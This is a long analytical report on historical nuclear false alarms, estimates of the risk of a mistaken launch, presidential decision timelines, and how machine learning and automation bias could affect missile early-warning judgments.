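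The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the alarm was resolved in six minutes. One National Security Archive summary says NORAD decided after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. The alarm ended because satellite data showed no incoming missiles and radar sites told the warning center that they weren't detecting an attack.

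The most famous story about this alarm may actually describe a different one. Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling President Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 3, 1980. The 2,200 figure perhaps fits June better, because the fault that month filled screens with 2s and zeros.

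Shortly before 2:30 a.m. on June 3, a display at the Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles. The episode lasted a little over half an hour.

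The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages to other command posts. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's officers couldn't see the outgoing messages.

Hart and Goldwater found that staff at all the command posts recognized the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. SAC and the Pentagon could also compare the display fed by NORAD with one fed directly by the satellites and coastal radars. NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat. But by then the Pentagon duty officer had called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew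 the alarm was false, and this set off further precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD gave the all-clear.

Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault, and the false missile warnings returned. SAC's crews started their engines again. That alert lasted about 17 minutes, and NORAD then switched to a backup computer.

The repairs were simple compared with building a new warning system. NORAD changed the format of its test messages, added a program to check outgoing warnings against the original data and gave its officers a display of what they were sending. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, NORAD also built a separate $16 million test center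 to prevent a repeat of the 1979 alarm. In 1985 GAO testified that NORAD was still having false events, and that NORAD's computers and those at other commands did not process data identically.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because people had caught the computer error. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that the same errors could have been far more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. The separate sensor display made the mistake easy to catch in 1980, but a real Soviet launch at the same moment could have made both displays look alarming.

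The 1995 alarm began on January 25, when a US-Norwegian team launched a rocket from Norway's coast to study the northern lights. Officers at Russia's Olenegorsk radar station saw what looked like a four-stage missile with an altitude and range similar to those of an American Trident II, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Russian planners worried that a single missile might explode at high altitude and blind their radars before a larger attack. The scientists had notified more than 30 countries, including Russia, but the notice never reached the radar operators.

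The alarm lasted from a few minutes to about half an hour, depending on the account, and ended when tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. The missing notice would have helped, but a second kind of sensor might not have helped much, because the rocket had a hot motor and a solid body like any missile.

Accounts also differ on how far up the chain of command the alarm went. President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time, and some Western writers have called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day. In Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), he finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. He rates the danger at about 3 out of 10,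 because the Russian system isn't designed to respond to a single missile and normally waits for nuclear detonations.

### Estimating the chance of a mistaken launch

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate from this history the annual probability that the US or Russia would launch in response to an attack that wasn't happening. They used a fault tree, a diagram engineers draw to work out which combinations of failures could cause an accident.

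In the model, a false alarm in a calm period leads to a launch only if it is serious enough for a threat assessment conference, officials promote it to a missile attack conference, and the leader decides to launch. A crisis adds another route to launch, because leaders may also have to respond to a lesser alarm that nobody has explained in time. The model also includes a terrorist nuclear explosion that one country mistakes for an attack by the other.

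The model treats false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that they arrive independently and at a constant average rate. To get the yearly rate of mistaken launches, it multiplies the rate of each type of alarm by the chance that every later safeguard fails, then adds up the results. If that total rate is x, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in t years is

1 − e^(−xt)

For lesser alarms in a crisis, one of the safeguards is time. If staff take an average of y minutes to explain a false alarm and the leader has w minutes to decide, the chance that the alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is

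e^(−w/y)

The alarm rates come from American records for 1977 to 1983. Each year had 43 to 255 display conferences about possible threats and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. For the chance of a US-Russian crisis, the model used a range of 0 to 6 percent a year, with 2 percent the most likely value, and it used a crisis length of 13 to 30 days. The computer drew values from these ranges 10,000 times to show how uncertain the answer was.

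In the main version, the average estimate was a 2 percent chance of mistaken nuclear war each year. The median was 0.9 percent, and the 90 percent range ran from 0.02 to 7 percent. A second version assumed that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times. Its average was 1 percent and its median 0.3 percent, so roughly half of the average risk came from crises, although these take up only a tiny part of the time. If both countries credibly moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median in the main version fell from 0.9 to 0.3 percent, because leaders would have longer to check a warning. (These figures come from the June 2013 preprint, which warns that the published article differs significantly.)

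The model's most important inputs are also its weakest. Nobody has ever launched in response to a false warning, so the probability of such a launch has to be estimated from the times it could have happened but didn't. The model starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average estimate of 1/(n + 2) after n chances with no launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that led a president to consider launching, the one in 1995. With that single case, the formula gives a one-in-three chance that a leader would launch. If Podvig is right that the alarm never reached Yeltsin, there are no cases and the estimate rises to one in two, a figure that mostly reflects the lack of evidence.

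The model also assumes that false alarms are independent, which is doubtful because the same chip caused both of the June 1980 alerts. Real military activity during a crisis could produce more false alarms just when leaders are most inclined to believe them. The model further assumes that Russia's system resembles America's and that alarm rates stayed similar for three decades, though NORAD stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some inputs are probably too high, while failures missing from the tree could make the total too low. The range and the comparisons between policies are therefore more useful than the 2 percent figure.

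### What machine learning could add

The most direct use of machine learning is to reject clutter. Software trained on many examples of natural heat sources, falling debris and sensor faults might discard them more reliably than a hand-written threshold. That could produce the gain in the Bayes example, where a tenfold cut in false alarms raised the probability that a single alarm was real from 9 to 50 percent. In the November 2026 article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi says Northrop Grumman's missile-sorting program would bring benefits if the software succeeds. That condition is fair, because the public record on the project consists mainly of its aims.

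Tracking is harder when a missile can maneuver. Once the missile's motor stops, an ordinary ballistic warhead follows a path that can be predicted with simple physics. A hypersonic glider can turn, so the area it might hit stays large for longer. Machine-learning models might narrow that area by recognizing common maneuvers. Saltini and colleagues describe an American radar, delivered in May 2025, that uses algorithms to separate warheads from other objects and supports defense against hypersonic missiles. The radar is evidence that sensors and software are improving, but not that machine learning can predict where a rival's glider will go.

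Faster correlation is perhaps the most valuable of these uses. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine data from different sensors, reducing false alarms and speeding up confirmation, though they infer this partly from official statements about priorities. To use invented numbers with the formula for unexplained alarms, if a leader has five minutes and staff need an average of two minutes to explain a false alarm, about 8 percent of false alarms would remain unexplained at the deadline. If software cut the average to one minute, the share would fall to about 0.7 percent. But Barrett and colleagues chose the formula for mathematical reasons and had little data to test it. The alarms that take longest to explain may also be the unusual ones that software handles worst.

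The past alarms only modestly support these hopes. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors were working properly, so better sorting of their data would not have removed the cause. A program that checked for inconsistent messages might have caught the faulty chip, but NORAD solved that problem with ordinary software. In 1995 faster trajectory analysis might have shortened the alarm.

### Where machine learning could fail

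Satellites have recorded many missile tests, so developers can train software to recognize a single launch. They lack data from a large attack, in which the enemy might also jam radars and destroy satellites, so they have to use simulations based on their own ideas about how an attack would unfold. A model trained this way might have rated the 1979 false alarm as very likely to be a real attack, because the false data came from a simulated one.

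Warning systems can also fail in conditions their designers didn't anticipate. The engineers of the Greenland radar hadn't allowed for echoes from the moon, and a machine-learning model can have similar gaps that are harder to find. It may classify an unfamiliar input as the closest familiar category, with high confidence. People make this mistake too, but those on duty in 1980 could notice that the numbers made no sense and call another command post.

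Agahi adds that software which detects a launch well may still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat. As an example of misplaced trust, she cites the conventional war with Iran in 2026. The US military used AI to help identify targets, and a February 28 strike hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people. She warns against acting on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. Choosing targets is a different task from detecting missiles, so the case is weak evidence of how accurate a warning model would be. It is more relevant to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

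A rival can also try to fool the software. Saltini and colleagues say one likely use of AI is to tell warheads from decoys, but the rival designs the decoys and may keep its best ones hidden until a war. Researchers have shown that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a learned classifier misidentify it. An attacker who understood a warning model might make real missiles look like clutter, and someone who wanted to start a war might make clutter look like missiles. Hart and Goldwater raised an older version of this worry when they asked whether officers could have recognized a real attack that began with a burst of false data.

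Even a model that usually gives the right answer may be poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and false alarms, and it learns to give accurate probabilities for that mixture. It then reports a 99.9 percent chance of attack on an ordinary day, when the chance of attack before the report was 1 in 100,000. Correcting for the rarity of attacks lowers the 99.9 percent to about 1 percent. An officer who saw the uncorrected figure might make a terrible mistake, even though the model had done what its training rewarded.

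To be 95 percent confident that a model gives a false alarm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, testers would need about 30,000 independent trials with no false alarms. That is feasible for ordinary clutter, which sensors record every day. Nobody can run the equivalent test with real attacks, so the claimed detection rate would still depend on simulations.

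## How the minutes between warning and launch are spent

Better sensors and software can make a warning more trustworthy, but a leader who plans to retaliate before impact also needs time to judge it. That time depends on how long the missile flies, how soon the leader learns of the launch and how long crews need to carry out an order.

### From detection to the last useful order

Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, put approximate times on these steps. Marsh was a US Navy lieutenant writing a master's thesis, and she built two connected timelines. The first covers sensors and computers, and the second adds the conferences in which officers and finally the president discuss the warning. This is roughly how the steps would run for one Soviet intercontinental missile with a 30-minute flight:

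| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | The satellite system sends a "quick look" report of a possible launch |
| 2 | A fuller report gives the probable launch point and direction |
| 2.5 | Computers label the event a threat or no threat, and duty officers can begin a Missile Display Conference |
| 5.5 to 9.5 | A radar confirms the launch |
| 6.5 to 9.5 | The president, now in a Missile Attack Conference, can begin to decide |
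| 24 to 27 | The last moment at which an order would still get the silo-based missiles out |
| 30 | Impact |

Marsh chose these times as reasonable for discussion; they aren't measurements. Newer satellites and computers have probably shortened some of them. No Missile Attack Conference had taken place by 1985, so that part of the timeline was guesswork even then.

The early conferences overlap with the wait for the radar. While officers talk, NORAD's Missile Warning Center calls the sensor sites to check that the detection is real. Other staff compare the object with the thousands already in orbit, look for solar activity that could mislead a sensor, and search for relevant intelligence. NORAD's commander then takes perhaps 30 seconds to state high or low confidence.

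After the computers have labeled the event, the wait for the radar lasts 3 to 7 minutes, depending on the missile's path and which radar is in position. A missile on a low, or "depressed", trajectory stays out of a radar's view for longer. Faster software can't shorten this wait, because the missile must first rise above the radar's horizon.

Next the president has to hear the options. Away from the White House, the equipment for this travels in the "nuclear football", which The Republic of Agora (2025) describes as a bag of more than 40 pounds containing communications gear and a booklet of attack plans. A small card called the "biscuit" carries the codes that prove the order comes from the president. Marsh's timeline sets aside no separate time for the briefing, so it uses up some of the minutes allotted to the president.

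After that, staff must encrypt and send the order, and the missile crews must decrypt it, check it and unlock their weapons. Marsh allowed 3 minutes for this, based on exercises. She thought 6 was more realistic for an actual order, because people would be shocked and some might not believe it. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, give launch times of 2 minutes for silo-based missiles and 12 for those on submarines. The submarine figure has little effect on the deadline, since a hidden submarine can fire after the enemy's warheads land.

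### Flight times

An intercontinental missile takes 25 to 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Flight times for submarine-launched missiles vary much more, because a submarine can choose how close to get to its target. Marsh used 9 to 12 minutes, but also gave a wider range of 4 to 15 minutes for Soviet submarines patrolling off the American coasts.

The flight time of a hypersonic weapon depends on its type and how far away it is launched. The six minutes that Lowther and McGiffin quoted for a hypersonic cruise missile applies only to a launch from close by. From 1,000 miles away, the same missile would need about 18 minutes. A submarine-launched ballistic missile covers that distance in about 12 minutes in Marsh's example, though warning systems may detect the cruise missile later. O'Brien pointed out that hypersonic gliders are slower than ordinary intercontinental missiles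 over a long flight.

### Calculating decision time

Decision time is what remains of the flight after everyone else has done their part:

decision time = flight time − (detection + assessment + convening) − (transmission + launch)

In Marsh's timeline, the first bracket takes 6.5 minutes if the radar confirms the launch quickly and 9.5 minutes if it confirms slowly. The second bracket takes 3 to 6 minutes. The table applies those figures to four flight times.

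| Confirmation and launch | 30-minute flight | 25-minute flight | 15-minute flight | 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick confirmation, 3-minute launch | 20.5 | 15.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Slow confirmation, 3-minute launch | 17.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | None |
| Quick confirmation, 6-minute launch | 17.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | None |
| Slow confirmation, 6-minute launch | 14.5 | 9.5 | None | None |

(For the slowest case with a 30-minute flight, Marsh printed 13.5, but her own figures add up to 14.5.)

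Writers on nuclear command differ on how long the president would have to decide, giving figures of about six minutes, under ten and fifteen. They may have calculated these differently, but all three figures are consistent with the table. About six minutes fits a submarine-launched missile with a fairly long flight and quick confirmation. Under ten fits an intercontinental missile with a short flight and slow procedures, and fifteen fits the same procedures with a longer flight.

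Some of the disagreement is also about when the president's time begins. Brown and Lewis quote an estimate of "at most twelve minutes" for an attack by intercontinental missiles. With a 30-minute flight and a 2-minute launch, that leaves 16 minutes for everything before the decision, far more than Marsh's 9.5. This is probably because Brown and Lewis start the president's time after senior commanders have described the options and their consequences, while Marsh starts it before that briefing. If the briefing is included, a president could therefore have fifteen minutes but spend much of that time listening to commanders.

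In the case of slow confirmation and a 3-minute launch, the technical steps take 12.5 minutes. If automation saved 2.5 of those minutes, a figure invented for illustration, the president's time would rise from 17.5 minutes to 20 with a 30-minute flight, a gain of 14 percent. With a 15-minute flight, it would double from 2.5 minutes to 5. With a 12-minute flight, the president would have 2 minutes instead of none.

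Saving time matters most when time is shortest, but it would be hard to do. Waiting for the radar takes seven of the 9.5 minutes before the president can begin to decide. The computers' evaluation and the NORAD commander's statement take only half a minute each, so making both instantaneous would save one minute. Automation may save more time in the briefing, where software could prepare and display the options, or in getting the order to the crews.

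### What waiting for the radar costs

The president could also save time by not waiting for the radar. Marsh compared two policies for retaliating before impact. Under what she called launch-on-warning, the president could act on a low-confidence report based on one kind of sensor. Under launch-under-attack, which she described as American policy at the time, the president would wait for a second kind of sensor and a high-confidence report.

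For an intercontinental missile, waiting takes at most 3 of the president's 20.5 minutes. Marsh estimated how much safety this adds. There had been six serious false alarms in six years. If the president responded to every one by launching, launch-on-warning would lead to an accidental nuclear war in about a year on average. She called this a lower bound because an unconfirmed alarm would have to last long enough to persuade the president.

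Under launch-under-attack, two false alarms have to overlap for long enough to carry out a launch. Marsh assumed that false alarms arrive independently at a rate λ of one a year. The chance that another one follows within k minutes is then

1 − e^(−λk) ≈ λk

For an intercontinental missile, she set k at 27 minutes, the flight time minus 3 minutes for launch. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance is about 0.00005, and such a pair of alarms would occur about once in 19,500 years. For a submarine-launched missile, k is 9 minutes, and the interval rises to about 58,000 years.

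In the second result, the risk looks lower for submarine-launched missiles only because two alarms are less likely to coincide in a shorter period. But the shorter flight may also leave no time for radar to confirm a warning, in which case a president who insisted on retaliating before impact would have to act on one sensor. The relevant interval would then be closer to Marsh's one year than to 58,000 years.

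Marsh's calculation also depends heavily on the two kinds of sensor producing false alarms independently. If 5 percent of false alarms affected both at once, through a shared computer fault for example, double alarms would occur about once every 20 years. She excluded sabotage and human error from her model of the sensors, and acknowledged that sabotage would raise the probability of an accident. Her comparison is still useful because it shows that waiting three minutes for confirmation would leave the president most of a 20-minute decision period but none of a 2.5-minute one.

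Officers can sometimes recognize a false alarm without a second sensor, because the predicted impact time passes and nothing happens. Marsh pointed out that if the system predicts impact in 10 minutes and officers are still conferring after 15, there was probably no launch. This check is of little use to a president who has to decide before the predicted impact.

### Whose time automation shortens

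"AI will shorten decision times" can be a promise that machines will finish their steps sooner or a warning that the leader will have to answer sooner. Both can be true of the same software, and the difference is whether the deadline moves:

change in decision time = minutes saved before the leader can begin − minutes by which the deadline moves forward

If software saves 2.5 minutes and the deadline for a decision stays the same, the leader gains 2.5 minutes to judge the warning. But if planners respond to the faster system by asking for an answer 5 minutes earlier, the leader has 2.5 minutes less than before, even though the system works as intended.

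The missile's flight time sets the outer limit, but the actual deadline depends on what the state is trying to save. If it wants to launch its silo-based missiles before warheads from Russia destroy them, the president has until about minute 24 to 27. But Marsh expected that a large attack might combine intercontinental missiles with submarine-launched ones, which could destroy much of the sensor network and many command posts within about 9 to 12 minutes. If planners want an order before that happens, the president must decide by around minute 6 to 9, although the silos would be safe for much longer. If they are content to rely on submarines, the president does not have to decide before the warheads land.

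The deadline is therefore partly a political choice. Brown and Lewis argue that a president who wants more time has to ask for it in the written guidance that tells the military what its nuclear plans must do. As long as the guidance requires a prompt response, officers will build plans and exercises around one. In 2013 the Obama administration directed the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of retaliation before impact in its plans, but to keep the ability to do it. Under such an instruction, a president is free to wait, but the procedures that create pressure to decide quickly remain in place.

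Whether the saved minutes give leaders more time to judge a warning depends largely on whether planners leave them unused or write new plans around them. Brown and Lewis quote Scott Sagan as saying that "tightly coupled" systems, in which each step quickly triggers the next, tend to have very rapid plans and little slack. Faster software could easily make a command system more tightly coupled. For instance, if forces begin to prepare for launch as soon as a program raises its estimate of the likelihood of an attack, advisers may be asking for a decision before the radar data arrive.

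China may be an example of this second kind of speed. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that it was investing heavily in AI decision support, partly to help its troops identify a disarming attack and respond to it faster. Quicker identification by itself would give Chinese leaders more time, but a quicker response could use up that time. The KGB was to use VRYAN, an older Soviet program, to compare Soviet and American strength and tell Soviet leaders when they would need to strike preemptively. A decision made on that basis would come before any enemy launch, so there would be no missile flight time in which to check it.

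Officers can also use the minutes saved by faster processing to check the warning. If they can wait for radar confirmation and still brief the president on time, the president gets a more reliable warning but no extra time to consider it. This may be the best use of the minutes when missile flight times are short, because two more minutes to consider an unconfirmed report are probably less useful than confirmation.

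### The Nuclear Biscuit experiments

How a president would use the available time is difficult to study because no president has faced a confirmed nuclear attack. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, built a virtual-reality simulation of the decision, named the Nuclear Biscuit after the card with the president's codes. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, where both were visiting researchers, they collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021. Their summary describes one experiment and two controlled observations.

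*15 minutes to save the world* (Borger, 2021) describes the simulation, which the journalist Julian Borger tried. The participant is sitting in the Oval Office when a siren sounds, and a military aide leads the way to an underground situation room. Sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, probably aimed at American missile silos, and the expected American death toll is 2 million. The national security adviser is stuck in traffic, and a Secret Service officer talks about evacuation while another voice explains the attack.

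A general on a screen points to a clock and warns that all the silo-based missiles will be lost when it reaches zero. The clock read 12 minutes and 44 seconds when Borger first heard about it. The aide then lays out three options, all of them nuclear strikes. The smallest would kill 5 to 15 million Russians and the largest 30 to 45 million. Borger rejected all three and ordered retaliation only after the first warheads had landed, confirming the attack.

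Most participants in the simulation chose to launch. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a 2026 podcast interview with Weiner, Riles says two-thirds did so, even though the simulation warned them of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. Kütt told Borger in December 2021 that the great majority had picked one of the three options and "only very few decided not to respond". That sounds like more than two-thirds, but Kütt was describing early results. It's also unclear how the researchers would count someone like Borger, who ordered a strike only after impact.

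The simulation is limited as evidence about presidents because its participants, students and policy professionals, knew that nobody would die and had never practiced the decision. Presidents may not have practiced it much either, since the researchers found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in a realistic drill. Weiner and Kütt conclude, in a seminar summary from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, that the findings call into question how far any president would meet the basic expectations of rational decision-making. In 2025 they deposited the transcripts and follow-up interviews in a public archive as *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025), with release set for that December.

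The effect of time pressure on participants is also hard to separate from the effects of the advice and options they were given. They were short of time, a general was urging them to save the missiles, and all three options they were given on paper were strikes. Any of these could have pushed them toward launching.

### How the list of options changes the choice

Weiner later tested the effect of the list of options alone in a survey experiment. Some people saw only nuclear strikes with different death tolls, and others saw the same strikes with an explicit option not to launch. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reported in August 2025 that more people declined to launch when that option was listed. The extra refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner thinks these people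 wanted a fourth option but didn't have the presence of mind to ask for one.

Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, summarize the finding in similar terms. Many people choose "no launch" when they can see that option, but most choose some form of retaliation when they can't. Neither account gives the size of the effect, so it's uncertain how many of the launches in the Nuclear Biscuit a fourth piece of paper would have prevented.

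In a related experiment, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,957 American adults online about an imaginary war with Iran. The United States was going to win the ground war, but between 100 and 40,000 Americans would die, depending on the version. One version mentioned political tension instead of deaths. Every participant could continue the war or end it with a nuclear strike. For half of them the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and for the other half 2 million.

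Everyone then answered a second question that listed both strikes and the ground war. Some people who had rejected a nuclear strike now chose the strike that would kill 100,000, because it looked better next to the one that would kill 2 million. Psychologists call this a decoy effect, and shops use it when they put an overpriced product beside the one they want to sell.

The clearest evidence for a decoy effect has to come from the people who had already turned down the smaller strike, because the only change for them was that a worse strike now appeared beside it. People who had first seen only the larger strike were getting a less deadly option for the first time, so they could switch without being inconsistent. Everyone also answered the two questions in the same order, and some may have changed their minds simply because they were asked again.

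Support also depended on how the survey presented the numbers. A strike that reduced expected American deaths from 8,000 to zero got more support than one that reduced them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both would save 8,000 lives. An officer or a program that prepares a president's briefing has to make many such choices, and could influence the decision without recommending anything.

These results apply only indirectly to a missile warning. The survey asked ordinary Americans whether to use nuclear weapons first in a conventional war, while a president facing a warning would have to decide whether to retaliate for an attack that might not be real. Fear of losing the missiles could make the list of options matter less, or make the president more dependent on it.

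### Whether extra minutes would have changed the choice

*Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) presents a formal model in which stress and bias increase leaders' errors of judgment and more time to decide reduces them. The benefit of time seems a natural assumption, but the paper doesn't test it.

The experiments give some reason to doubt that more time would improve the decision. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* describes no countdown, and its participants were told to read the scenario carefully, yet the added option still changed their answers. In the Nuclear Biscuit, Borger had minutes left after making his decision and couldn't think of anything else to do. Weiner thought that some participants picked an option just to end the experience. A longer countdown might have prolonged these people's stress without improving their choice.

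Other participants told the researchers they wished they knew more. Extra time could have helped them if it had brought new information. In three more minutes, word could arrive that a radar has detected nothing, or the national security adviser could join the call. Someone could also ask whether waiting is possible, though a list of options that included waiting would make that clear in seconds.

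The published descriptions of these studies report no comparison between short and long deadlines, so they can't show how much a few extra minutes gained through automation would help. A direct test would give some participants five minutes and others fifteen, separately vary whether "do not launch" is on the list of options, and let new sensor reports arrive only in some of the longer sessions.

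## How people judge a warning that a machine has assessed

A warning computer can classify a satellite signal in seconds, but someone then has to decide whether to believe the result. The best-known person to face that decision is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who rejected a computer's warning in 1983.

### Petrov and the alarm of September 1983

Petrov was the duty officer at a command center south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on September 26, the center's computer reported a missile launch from the United States. Within minutes it had reported five, and the alarm rose to "missile attack". According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But operators could also look at the picture from the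 satellite's sensors, and it did not confirm the launches. Petrov told the next command center that he judged the alarm false.

The doubt lasted about five minutes, according to WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017). Ground radars could hardly have settled it in that time. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), they would have given at most about 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30.

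The likely cause was sunlight. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds above a missile field in Montana reflected the sun into the satellite's infrared sensors, and that the software mistook the glare for rocket exhaust. The sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up this way near the autumn equinox. The official investigation reportedly also found that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting.

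Petrov could draw on knowledge that the software didn't use. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he thought a surprise attack unlikely even in that tense autumn. He also knew that false alarms happened and that the satellite system was new, having formally entered service only nine months earlier. None of this proved that the alarm was false, because an attacker might begin with a few missiles aimed at radars or leaders. Petrov always said he had relied more on gut feeling than on logic.

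Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, and some say he did it by not passing the alarm to his superiors. Podvig disputes much of this. The computer's alarm apparently went automatically all the way to the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed it up the same chain. Officers at several higher command centers could still have recognized the error. Soviet plans also called for launching only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Podvig thinks leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which opens the channels for a later launch order. Chatham House, a London policy institute, also says a preliminary command was possible, but it gives Petrov more credit for calming the situation.

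Few Soviet documents on such incidents are available, so nobody can be sure how the General Staff would have reacted if Petrov had confirmed the attack. He probably wasn't the last barrier to a launch. Soviet forces in peacetime were physically unable to carry out a launch order, but a preliminary command would have removed that safeguard.

Soviet officers were used to machines that made mistakes. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about 30 command centers of the missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognized the order as an error. Podvig thinks the warning system's poor reputation made its operators more willing to dismiss false alarms. If so, making a warning system more reliable may also make its operators less inclined to doubt it.

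### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite having good reason to think it is better than their own judgment.

Some deference to a good machine is sensible. Suppose, hypothetically, that a program classifies 99.9 percent of signals correctly, an officer classifies 95 percent correctly, and their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree about whether a signal is a missile, the program is right about 98 percent of the time. In this example, an officer who always deferred to the program would make fewer errors than one who never did.

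A warning system's record comes almost entirely from days without an attack. An officer could therefore learn to trust the system over years of quiet days and then trust its alarms too, even though most alarms may be false, as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule.

A very accurate machine also gives its users little practice at catching errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, lists loss of skill among the ways AI could raise nuclear risk.

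Overruling the machine can also be personally risky, because an officer who does so may have to take the blame for a mistake alone instead of sharing it with the system's designers. According to the National Security Archive, Petrov was certain on the night of the alarm that nobody would have objected if he had reported the warning as a real attack. He believed that investigators later tried to make him a scapegoat to avoid admitting that the system had entered service too early.

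In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a chain of human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles both contributed, as did the units' established practice of favoring the automated settings. In nuclear command, too, putting a person at the controls doesn't guarantee an independent check, because an organization can train its people to accept the machine's assessment by default.

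People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's correct assessment. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgment instead.

In nuclear warning, these two mistakes have very different consequences. Believing a false alarm could start a nuclear war, while doubting a real one does much less harm if the state can still retaliate after impact. Such a state can therefore tolerate a good deal of distrust. Trusting the machine is also less dangerous when it assesses the alarm as probably false.

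### Experiments with military advice

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an airplane in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more. In most of these they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from an AI program or a human analyst, and the survey described the source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

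Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence in the technology among people who know a little about it. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, and the rates measure the advice's overall influence, which is only partly due to bias.

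Kahn and colleagues analyzed good and bad advice separately. In May 2025 they ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the airplane to check the answer themselves.

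The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those where the advice was correct, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. A statistical model that adjusted for differences between the groups predicted that 8.3 percent of cadets and 18.2 percent of the public would follow the advice when it was wrong. The cadets were clearly less prone to automation bias, but some still followed wrong advice on a task they could check by eye.

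Both groups seemed to reject correct advice much more often, the cadets in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures probably exaggerate distrust, because the analysis seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice, rather than only those where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, as the paper describes. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44 percent of them, there would be about 519 such trials, and the paper reports 516. Cadets whose first answer was already right would have been counted as rejecting advice that agreed with them, because they did not change their answer.

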